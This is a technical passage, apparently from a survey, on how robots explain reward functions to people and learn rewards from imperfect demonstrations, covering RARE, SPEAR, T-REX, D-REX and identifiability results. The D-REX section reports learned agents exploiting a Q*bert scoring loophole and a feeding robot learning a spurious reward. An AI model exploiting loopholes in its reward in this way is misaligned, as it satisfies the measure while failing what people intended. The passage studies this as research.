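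The formula still ranks the candidates correctly, so a robot that only needs the most likely gap can use it. It causes problems when the degree of confidence matters, as it does in deciding whether to interrupt someone. A robot that updates its beliefs with these scores after every move could still become confident, but only by counting the early moves again each time. A simple fix is to take the logarithm of each likelihood before applying the softmax, which gives Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities.

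### Choosing what to say and when

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is a list of n yes-or-no variables that record which components the person knows about. Besides moving blocks or flying drones, the robot can make a statement that switches one of these variables from no to yes. A statement helps only by changing what the person does, and it is worth making if the team then earns more reward than it would have if the robot had said nothing.

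To choose the statement, the robot simulates the rest of the task from the current state, using the policy that it attributes to the person, and adds up the true reward. It then repeats the simulation with each policy for someone who knows exactly one more component of the reward, and picks the component that gives the highest total. For the walker, the first simulation yields a total reward of 10 and the one that adds the right-hand prize yields 100, so the robot mentions that prize. In the version that Tabrez and colleagues describe, the robot fills in a template that names the planned action, the failure it would lead to and the part of the reward responsible.

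Adding one component at a time keeps the message short, but it can miss facts that help only when the person learns them together. Suppose the walker also doesn't know about a pit on the short route to the right, which subtracts 200 from the reward, and that a longer route avoids it. Told only about the prize, the walker takes the short route and ends up with 100 − 200 = −100. Told only about the pit, the walker still goes left and earns 10. Told about both, the walker would take the longer route and earn 100. But neither fact alone improves on 10, so the search stops without adding either.

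A later paper from the same laboratory, *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023), gives a different rule for when to speak. In its setting, drones recommend a route to a person searching for hidden targets. The recommendation can change suddenly as the drones gather sensor readings, and the person may ignore it if they don't know why it changed. The system justifies a recommendation when the benefit of doing so outweighs the disruption of interrupting. The benefit depends on how much the reward the system expects from its route differs from the reward the person expects from their own, and on how much the two routes differ, with nearby differences counting for more.

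In the corridor, the first difference is 100 − 10 = 90. If the walker believed the left prize was worth 100, this difference would be zero, and only the difference in routes would reveal the disagreement. The rule assumes that the person still believes whatever the drones last told them, rather than inferring their reward from their moves, so it avoids RARE's search through subsets. That assumption is reasonable when the drones are the only source of information, as in this search task, but the rule would not reveal what a newcomer had never known.

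### Testing explanations on a Sudoku board

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people from a university, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. Each person shared a six-by-six board with a robot arm called Sawyer, and the two filled their own halves with coloured blocks at the same time. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. Players started with the row nearest to them, so the two halves met in the middle. There, an early choice by one player could leave the other with no legal colour. Players could not move a block after placing it.

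Before placing each block, the person put it in a staging area and did a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. The robot had worked out every solution to the board in advance, and it interrupted if the chosen block would make the puzzle impossible to finish. It told ten people only that the move would lead to failure. It told another ten this and also which rule the move would eventually break. The remaining six made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

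Of the 10 people warned without a reason, 8 placed a fatal block that ended the game early, compared with 2 of the 10 who were given a reason. Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted this difference and give no significance test for it, but Fisher's exact test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.02. People who ignored the warning without a reason said they did not trust it because the move looked legal to them. Of the two who ignored an explained warning, one was too absorbed in the game to take it in and the other had begun to treat the robot as a competitor.

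The questionnaire results were more mixed. People who heard reasons rated the robot as more helpful than did those who heard bare warnings (p < 0.009) and those it never interrupted (p = 0.013). They also rated it as more intelligent than the uninterrupted group did (p = 0.003), but not significantly more intelligent than the group with bare warnings did (p = 0.225). Only the comparison with bare warnings isolates the effect of giving reasons, and it showed no clear effect on perceived intelligence, although Tabrez and colleagues count their hypothesis about intelligence as confirmed. Ratings of how sociable the robot was did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.1).

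Comparisons with the uninterrupted group are hard to interpret because people ended up in it by playing well rather than by random assignment. Its six members may have judged the robot differently because they were better at the puzzle or because the robot never spoke to them.

A deeper problem with treating the study as a test of reward repair is that participants had already heard about all three reward components: the row rule, the rule about touching colours and victory. The experimenters had taught everyone the rules and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles before the game. A person who placed a fatal block may have known both rules but failed to see several moves ahead. One participant's comment fits this reading: "I learnt to think of moves ahead when Sawyer helped me once". The useful part of the explanation may have been that the move would break a rule later, which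 concerns planning.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence, for its size, that people heed a warning more often if it comes with a reason. It gives little evidence that RARE can identify what someone doesn't know. Both interrupted groups had the same robot making the same inference, and a robot could recognise a fatal move from a table of solutions alone. Testing the inference would require hiding different rules from different people and checking whether the robot named the right one.

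The computation RARE needs also grows quickly with the number of reward components. Three components give 8 candidate reward functions, but 20 give more than a million, and the robot's planner must also track every combination of known and unknown components in every physical state. In a short companion paper, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez and Hayes acknowledge that the method easily becomes intractable for non-trivial reward functions. They suggest assuming in advance that people know certain components, approximating the reward with fewer components, or merging similar states. None of these would help with imagined rewards, such as the toll on the way right, because RARE's candidates contain only components of the true reward function.

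### Describing larger gaps in ordinary words

*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) presents the successor to RARE, called SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Explanation for Augmenting Rewards). SPEAR addresses a different problem from RARE, which is how to describe the missing part of the reward. The paper's main example is a person trying to leave a building without knowing where the fires are. Nobody could use a list of the coordinates of every burning cell, so the robot needs a phrase that the person understands and that steers them onto a safe route.

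SPEAR starts from an estimate of the person's reward function, simulates the route the person would take, and adds up the true reward along the way. Whenever the total falls to the designer's failure threshold, SPEAR marks the state responsible. It then looks for phrases that cover all the marked states. The designer supplies these phrases in advance, such as "in the central hallway", each with a test for whether it is true in a given state. SPEAR can also combine phrases, for example to pick out the parts of the central hallway that have a fire extinguisher.

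Choosing among the phrases is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers. Here each $x_j$ is 1 if the robot uses phrase j and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\min_x \; \sum_j c_j x_j + L \sum_k \sum_j v_{kj} x_j \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_j u_{ij} x_j \ge 1 \;\text{ for every marked state } i$$

The cost $c_j$ can be the length of phrase j. $u_{ij}$ is 1 if phrase j covers marked state i, and $v_{kj}$ is 1 if it covers the k-th state on the safe route the person should take. L is a large penalty for warning the person away from that route.

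Suppose L is 1,000, each word adds a penalty of 1, and two cells on the person's path are burning. "The centre hallway" covers both fires and none of the safe route, so its penalty is 3. "The north half of the building" also covers both, but it includes two cells of the safe route, so its penalty is 6 + 2,000. A phrase that covers only one of the fires doesn't meet the constraint by itself. The robot therefore warns about the centre hallway. If the only phrase available were the one about the north half, SPEAR would lower the value of those two cells in its own copy of the reward, look for another way out that the phrase doesn't cover, and repeat the procedure.

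SPEAR is faster than earlier methods for describing regions of a state space, in large part because it tolerates loose language. Tabrez and colleagues compare it with a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah, which searches for an exact description and takes 60 to 120 seconds with 10 phrases. SPEAR takes less than 50 seconds with nearly 10,000. Its running time grows linearly with the number of phrases, while the earlier method's grows exponentially. SPEAR's running time also grows polynomially with the number of states, so simplifying the map saves more time than trimming the vocabulary.

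SPEAR takes the estimate of the person's reward as an input, so these figures don't show that it infers rewards thousands of times faster than RARE. If the estimate is wrong, so is the advice. In the 2021 evacuation tests, simulated agents stood in for people and headed for the nearest exit they had found while exploring. SPEAR's advice substantially raised their reward on 25-by-25-cell maps, both when every move succeeded and when 15% went astray. In another demonstration, one robot stopped a second from throwing away an energy drink by telling it that putting the drink in the trash carried a bad reward. The two robots represented the table differently, so they could not simply exchange reward functions.

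An imprecise statement can give a person false beliefs that the reward totals don't capture. After hearing that the centre hallway is on fire, a person may avoid cells that are safe, because they have replaced the missing reward component with a partly false one. This is harmless if they leave by the right exit and never come back, but it could matter if they later decide where to look for a missing colleague. SPEAR measures success by the behaviour that a statement produces on this occasion, so an overstatement can count as a full repair.

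The journal version, *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025), adds two studies with people. In the first, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics saw the best behaviour in each of five tasks and ranked three statements by how well each would have led someone to it. One statement gave coordinates, one described the bad states exactly in words, and one used looser words, such as "cereals" instead of the red and the purple cereal. The researchers generally preferred the looser words, and 9 of the 12 chose them for future tasks. They tended to prefer coordinates to exact words in two simple navigation tasks, but exact words to coordinates in the more complex rescue and cleaning tasks. Nobody had to act on the advice, so this study measured opinions about it.

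### Explaining the reward or saying what to do

Instead of explaining the reward, a robot that knows the best policy can simply tell the walker to go right. The second study in the 2025 paper compares these two kinds of advice. Tabrez and colleagues gave 38 people recruited online the same five tasks. Half got step-by-step plans. GPT-4 had written these from descriptions of the behaviour by participants in the first study, and experts had checked them. The other half got statements about the reward, such as which coloured cells to avoid.

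| Average result | Reward statements | Step-by-step plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with the correct final choice (of 5) | 4.31 | 4.74 |
| Tasks with correct knowledge of the situation (of 5) | 4.11 | 1.82 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 4.66 |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 2.73 |

Only the differences in knowledge and trust are statistically significant, not those in correct choices or mental load. The advantage in knowledge is large, but it comes partly from the study's design, because the reward statements told people the hidden facts about the situation and the plans did not. People with either kind of advice made nearly all the right choices, so the tasks were too easy to show which kind works better. Some people who got plans wrote that they had just followed them, while others wanted to know why the plan was best.

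Knowing about the reward should help when the situation changes. A walker who knows about the +100 can find it again after someone moves it to the far left, while one who has only learned to go right cannot. The five tasks did not include such a change after the advice, so this advantage is plausible but untested there.

A much larger set of experiments shows how far instructions alone can go. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, developed a method for finding short tips of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The method uses records of how people have played in the past, together with $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. For each candidate tip, the program goes through the old games, replaces the player's action by the recommended one wherever the condition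 holds, and adds up the $Q^*$ values. It picks the tip with the highest total:

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t}\oplus\rho\big)$$

Here k is the number of recorded games, and $a_{i,t}\oplus\rho$ is the player's action after any replacement by tip ρ. Tips about very harmful mistakes score high, while tips about harmless mistakes get no credit, even if those mistakes are frequent.

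In the original corridor, with no discounting, the first step left loses no reward, because the walker can still turn round and collect 100. The second step is the serious mistake, because it ends the walk with only 10. The best tip for a single cell should therefore be to turn round just before the left prize. But a walker who doesn't know about the +100 and follows only that tip will go back to the start, head left again and shuttle between the two cells forever. The scoring method doesn't account for this loop because it assumes that the tip barely changes which situations people get into, and that they play perfectly after following it. Bastani and colleagues report that the first assumption held up well in their data.

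Their experiments used a virtual kitchen in which the player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. They derived tips from one group's games and tested them on new players, 1,317 in a fully staffed kitchen and 1,011 in a kitchen that lost its chef after two rounds. They randomly gave each new player the algorithm's tip, the tip that earlier players most often recommended, a tip based on how often the best policy takes each action, or no tip.

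| Final round | Fewest possible steps | Average with the algorithm's tip | Optimal play with that tip | Optimal play in the other groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully staffed | 20 | 22.5 | 35% | 24–29% |
| Without the chef | 34 | 37.1 | 19% | Under 1% |

In both kitchens, the algorithm's tip led to significantly faster final rounds than each of the alternatives. In the kitchen without a chef, players with no tip took four rounds to reach the level that players with the algorithm's tip reached in their first. The algorithm's tip there was that the server should cook twice. Earlier players had correctly recommended that the server cook, but only once. The tip based on frequency, that the sous-chef should plate twice, made players slower than having no tip, probably because it concerned the end of the game, when cooking had already caused the delay.

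These players knew the reward, because the experimenters told them to finish quickly and paid them a bonus for it. They lacked a good plan and, at first, information about how quickly each worker did each job, which the game revealed only after an assignment. A method that attributes every mistake to a missing reward component would have produced no useful advice for them. The tips worked because the method only has to find where people's actions lose reward, without identifying why they go wrong.

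Fewer people followed the algorithm's tip than the one from earlier players, especially in the kitchen without a chef. The advice looked wrong because the server is slow at cooking, and people had learned in two rounds with a full staff never to give it that job. More people followed the tip as they gained experience, and many later discovered improvements it did not mention. None of the four groups received a reason with the tip. Adding one seems worth trying, given how many people ignored Sawyer's unexplained warnings. Bastani and colleagues have since published this work in *Management Science* as *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

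### How much of the reward to explain

If the machine knows the whole reward function, it could also skip the inference and tell the person everything. In the corridor, it would need only one sentence to say that there is a +10 on the left and a +100 on the right. This would help the walker who had never heard of the +100, and the machine wouldn't first have to watch anyone go the wrong way. Inferring what the person doesn't know is worth the trouble only when the full explanation is too long or the person needs the information quickly.

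Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes explanations that describe features and their weights from those that show the resulting behaviour, and proposes an experiment to compare them. Their *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the results. Stating the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex reward functions. But people understood less and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew, and complete or nearly complete information was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other approach except direct statement, and were associated with a lower workload when the reward was complex.

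In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found the same trade-off across several experiments, including some in which people did several tasks at once, and also found that the choice of abstraction has to suit the task and the person. This is a problem for SPEAR too, because a designer has to write its phrases by hand for each new setting.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate the abstractions automatically. They look for a grouping Z of the features X that still lets people predict the reward Y, and maximise

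$$I(Y;Z) - \lambda\, I(X;Z)$$

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. The first term rewards groupings that reveal a lot about the reward, the second penalises complicated ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a map has four equally common kinds of terrain that cost 1, 2, 9 and 10. Naming each kind takes 2 bits and allows perfect predictions. Calling the first two "cheap" and the others "expensive" takes 1 bit, and someone who assumes the average cost of each group is off by 0.5. Putting all four into one group takes no bits, but the average error rises to 4.

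In experiments on navigation and on collecting coloured samples, more complex groupings were associated with a higher workload, and larger prediction errors were associated with a poorer understanding of the features. Sanneman and colleagues measured that understanding by asking people to rank the features by importance. They then divided the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both the person's ranking and the true one by the number that appear in either. For example, a person who ranks three features and gets two of the three pairs right and one backwards scores 2/4, because both orderings of the reversed pair count in the denominator.

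They also tested whether people could tell which behaviour the reward favours. Larger prediction errors correlated with worse answers in the navigation task, but not significantly in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to show on a screen. So a person can know which features matter without being able to work out what to do, and a coach meant to change someone's behaviour should test both.

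An agent can also convey its reward function by demonstrating behaviour, and Lee (2024) studies how to teach people this way in a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. In the corridor, a robot that walks past the start and on to the right shows that something there is worth the trip, but it would walk the same way if it knew nothing about the left prize. A person learning from demonstrations faces the same ambiguity as a robot that infers rewards from people's behaviour, and a sentence about the two prizes would resolve it. The same is true when the robot is the learner and explains what it needs to be taught, as in the work of Merker and colleagues.

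## Learning a reward from demonstrations that fall short of what the person wants

A robot that learns from demonstrations must infer the reward from what a person does, whereas a coach that has the complete reward function can compare it with what the person seems to know. People make mistakes while demonstrating, and some never show part of what they want. A robot can learn to do better than its teacher, but only for some of the teacher's failings.

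### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Much later work builds on a method that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as a set of demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so assumes the least beyond those averages. If every action has a certain outcome, this gives the Boltzmann model for whole trajectories:

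$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau'))$$

Here φ(τ) is the vector of features summed along the trajectory and w is the vector of reward weights. The normalising constant Z sums over every trajectory the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $\bar\phi$ is the average of the demonstrated features, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

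$$L(w) = w\cdot\bar\phi - \log Z(w)$$

Differentiating log Z gives the features of each trajectory weighted by its probability, which is the model's expected features. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar\phi - \mathbb{E}_{w}[\phi(\tau)]$$

The learner raises the weight of each feature that appears more in the demonstrations than the model predicts, lowers the weight of each that appears less, and stops when the predictions match the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues used this method to learn which roads taxi drivers in Pittsburgh prefer, from over 100,000 miles of GPS data.

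Suppose a walker who knows about both prizes, with β = 0.01, makes 100 walks in the corridor, going left in 23, going right in 56 and standing still in 21. With both weights at zero, the model gives each outcome a probability of one third. The gradient is 0.23 − 0.33 = −0.10 for the left prize and 0.56 − 0.33 = 0.23 for the right one. Gradient ascent converges to weights of about 0.09 for the left prize and 0.98 for the right.

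The original method handles random transitions poorly because it multiplies each trajectory's score by the probability of its transitions. On the icy path from earlier, where only three attempts in ten reach the +100, the model at β = 0.05 predicts that 94% of walkers go right and that 98% of those arrive, as if walkers could choose whether they slip. Maximum causal entropy, a later version, corrects this by letting each action depend only on what the person could know at the time. It predicts that 63% go right and 30% of those arrive. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for any environment with random transitions. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when there is no randomness.

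### Slips disappear, omissions stay

The model treats the walks left as slips, so a robot that has learned the weights 0.09 and 0.98 doesn't have to reproduce them. It can choose the option with the highest reward by going right every time, which earns 100, compared with the walker's average of about 58.

Suppose a walker with β = 0.05 doesn't know about the +100 prize on the right. This walker goes left 45% of the time, and goes right or stands still about 27% of the time each. The fitted weights are 0.5 for the left prize and 0 for the right one, so the robot goes left every time and earns 10. The walker averages 32, because it sometimes goes right by accident and earns the +100. The robot ignores the right prize, as the walker does, but never reaches it by accident. More demonstrations from this walker would only make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

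The method can therefore correct noisy execution, where the person still chooses their best option more often than any other. But if the person consistently leaves something out, the method leaves it out too, whether they don't know about it or, like the teacher with the laptop, don't pay attention to it.

### The scale of the reward

The fitted weights of 0.09 and 0.98 are about a hundredth of the true rewards, 10 and 100, because choices alone reveal only β times the reward. For two options, rearranging the Bradley-Terry model gives

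$$\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)] = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If someone picks A 75% of the time, the right-hand side is log 3, or about 1.1. The difference in return is then about 1.1 if β = 1 and 11 if β = 0.1.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot uses only the learned reward. But suppose A takes more energy and an engineer subtracts 5 points from its reward for that. A robot that assumed β = 1 would now choose B, and one that assumed β = 0.1 would still choose A. The scale also matters when a learner pools data from several people. If it assumes the same β for everyone, it will mistake a careless person's strong preference for a weak one.

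### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even when the learner knows β and how the person plans, the demonstrations usually fit more than one reward. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and they call the set of rewards that fit the feasible set. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still describes the reward as unidentifiable from demonstrations alone.

A rational and patient walker goes right in the ordinary corridor whether the left prize is worth 10 or 90. On the icy path, the same walker should go right if that prize is worth 10 and left if it is worth 90.

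Noisy choices would reveal the value of the left prize, but they don't remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied people who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and assumed that the observer knows their policy π exactly. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

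$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here λ is the size of the randomness bonus and corresponds to 1/β. Since v can be anything, the observer has one free number per state. In the corridor, the walker can step left or right in each of seven cells, so there are 14 unknown rewards but only seven observed probabilities, which leaves seven numbers undetermined.

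For example, the +100 could be a reward for reaching the prize on the right, or it could be a reward for the action "step right" at the start, with a penalty of 100 for stepping back. Both give every completed walk the same total, so they predict the same choices. If someone puts a glass wall just to the right of the start, a walker with the first reward goes left for the +10, while a walker with the second keeps pushing against the glass, earning 100 points each time.

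The glass wall is an experiment that distinguishes the two rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the ambiguity into two kinds. Observing the person in other environments can remove experimental ambiguity. The rest is representational, which means it makes no difference to behaviour in any environment, as with the choice of units or a constant added to every state. For rewards attached to states, they proved that a learner free to design the environments needs only a logarithmic number of them to remove all the experimental ambiguity. If the learner has to pick from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time is close to optimal.

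Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for this that can be run in advance. They write the formula above once for each demonstrator and set the two rewards equal, which gives linear equations in two unknown value functions. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

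Some environments fail this test no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather or a market price, changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. For example, people's choices can't reveal how much they like sunshine if none of those choices affect it. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which an incompletely identified reward still produces the best policy in a new environment. Assuming that the reward is linear in a short list of features makes it easier to identify.

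All these results assume that the demonstrators optimise the reward the learner is trying to infer. A walker who doesn't know about the +100 will ignore it in every environment, so even perfect identification would recover the walker's incomplete reward.

If no further evidence is available, the robot still has to act. Most methods pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the option with the smallest loss under the worst reward in the set. Suppose a robot knows that the right prize is worth 100 and, from watching the rational walker, that the left one is worth between 0 and 100. In the ordinary corridor, it can go right without risk. On the icy path, going right could lose up to 70 and going left up to 30, so if it has to commit to one of them, it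 should go left. The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the demonstrations are for that task. It is 0 for the ordinary corridor and 30 for the icy path, even though the evidence is the same.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A robot that matches a demonstrator's average features performs about as well as the demonstrator, but a ranking of the demonstrations can provide more information. Suppose a person gives up after one, two and three steps to the right on different walks, and says that the longer walks were better. A maximum-entropy model fitted to these walks would average two steps. A reward that explains the ranking increases with every step, so a robot that maximises it carries on to the prize, which no demonstration reached. It would also walk into a pit at the fourth step, because the method assumes that the trend continues.

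Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). A neural network assigns a reward to each observation. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry model on pairs of short clips from two demonstrations, so that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration tends to have the higher total reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward. The ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would otherwise be consistent with any demonstration.

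In the main tests, T-REX learned each of eight Atari games from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The score was hidden in the screen images given to the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. T-REX's scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

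T-REX also worked with less reliable rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, the majority choice was right only 63% to 88% of the time across games, yet T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also beat the best human in three of five games when trained on demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score.

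For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation, then added the usual penalty for effort to the learned reward. This convention is sensible, but one cannot tell from the rankings how much effort a given improvement is worth.

### Ranking demonstrations by adding noise

Later in 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum) introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which removed the need for a person to rank anything. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of that policy's actions with random ones. It assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level and passes them to T-REX. Features that become more common as the noise increases tend to get low rewards.

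D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. The table lists some Atari scores for D-REX and T-REX. The two methods had different demonstrations, so the useful comparison is between each method's score and its own demonstrations for the same game.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learned policy | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learned policy |
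| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |

The Q*bert scores are weak evidence that either method learned what the demonstrator wanted. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed, and its learned reward matched the real score poorly. On the other Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 39% on average.

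The D-REX paper also proves when a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. If the learned reward is linear with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, a sufficient condition is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations D fall short of the best policy in true return. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the discounted feature totals of the best policy and those of the learned one, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad, since there is more room for improvement. But it is still demanding because with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a single state adds 2 to the right side.

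The corridor shows how the assumption about noise can fail. A walker who always goes left earns 10. A completely random walker reaches the right prize a quarter of the time, because it is three times as far away, and so earns 32.5 on average. Noise improves on this demonstrator, but D-REX would rank the random walks last and learn that the right prize should be avoided. Brown and colleagues say that the imitated policy must be clearly better than random, and here it is worse. They checked that noise made performance worse in all nine of their tasks, but the demonstrators in those tasks were partly trained on the true reward and so had no consistent omissions.

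Critics have found problems with D-REX even where noise does make performance worse. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) pointed out that it uses only the order of the noise levels. With three trajectories, its training objective puts the return of the middle one halfway between the others, whether that trajectory had 1% noise or 50%. In ten simulated tasks, they found that performance usually falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and that the curve's shape depends on the task. Their method fits such a curve and trains a reward to match it. Its rewards had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. It also taught a real robot to return table-tennis balls 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than the person who demonstrated. But it estimates the curve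 with a reward inferred from the same demonstrations, so it has no obvious way to detect something that all the demonstrations leave out.

A policy can also do worse than acting at random. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) gives the example of a policy that moves backward in a task that rewards moving forward, and proposes other ways to degrade a policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also questions whether performance falls steadily as noise increases in complex domains, and instead infers differing levels of expertise from the demonstrations.

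A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a good reward either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated trajectories by adding noise to an expert policy and ranked them by the true reward. For a robot that feeds a patient, a reward learned from over 52,000 comparisons predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an arm-reaching task, the learned reward predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% with the true reward.

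The feeding robot had almost always seen the spoon approach the face from the front. It therefore learned a reward that increased as the spoon moved further back, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than one at the mouth. The rankings were correct, but they covered too few situations to distinguish "closer to the mouth" from "further back". New comparisons between trajectories of the same kind could not reveal the error.

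### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrations from people with different levels of skill can narrow the feasible set of reward functions even if nobody ranks the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) analyses a learner given demonstrations from one optimal expert and several weaker ones, along with an upper limit on how much return each weaker expert loses.

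Suppose the expert goes right, to a prize known to be worth 100. The left prize is then worth at most 100. If a second, weaker demonstrator goes left and is known to lose at most 95 by doing so, the left prize must be worth at least 5. A weaker demonstrator helps most when they behave differently from the expert and lose little by it. They add nothing if they behave exactly like the expert or if the limit on their loss is very loose. A limit that is too low makes the learner rule out the true reward. For example, if the left prize is really worth 10 but the learner is told that the second demonstrator loses at most 20, it will infer that the prize is worth at least 80.

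Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a limit $\epsilon_k$, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The method then picks the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. Kim and colleagues proved that, if the demonstrators vary enough, this can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to following that policy. They also constructed cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error however good the data become. Maximum-entropy learning tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, including the detours they share.

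They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made wrong calls to the others. A small language model trained with the new method on all five demonstrators preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

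These demonstrators lacked knowledge of shortcuts and tools, so the tests are better evidence about gaps in skill than about gaps in what people want. The limits are also hard to obtain in practice, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. Still, the results show that the robot can learn what one person consistently leaves out if other people leave out different things. If none of the walkers know about the +100, twenty of them would teach the robot no more about it than one would.

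## Detecting features that the learner lacks or the demonstrations neglected

An inverse reinforcement learner picks the best of its candidate rewards even when none of them is good. A feature that matters to the person may be missing from the learner's feature set, or the demonstrations may contain too little information about it. In both cases a sensible person can look careless, and several methods use this apparent carelessness to detect the missing feature or information.

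### Low apparent rationality as a warning

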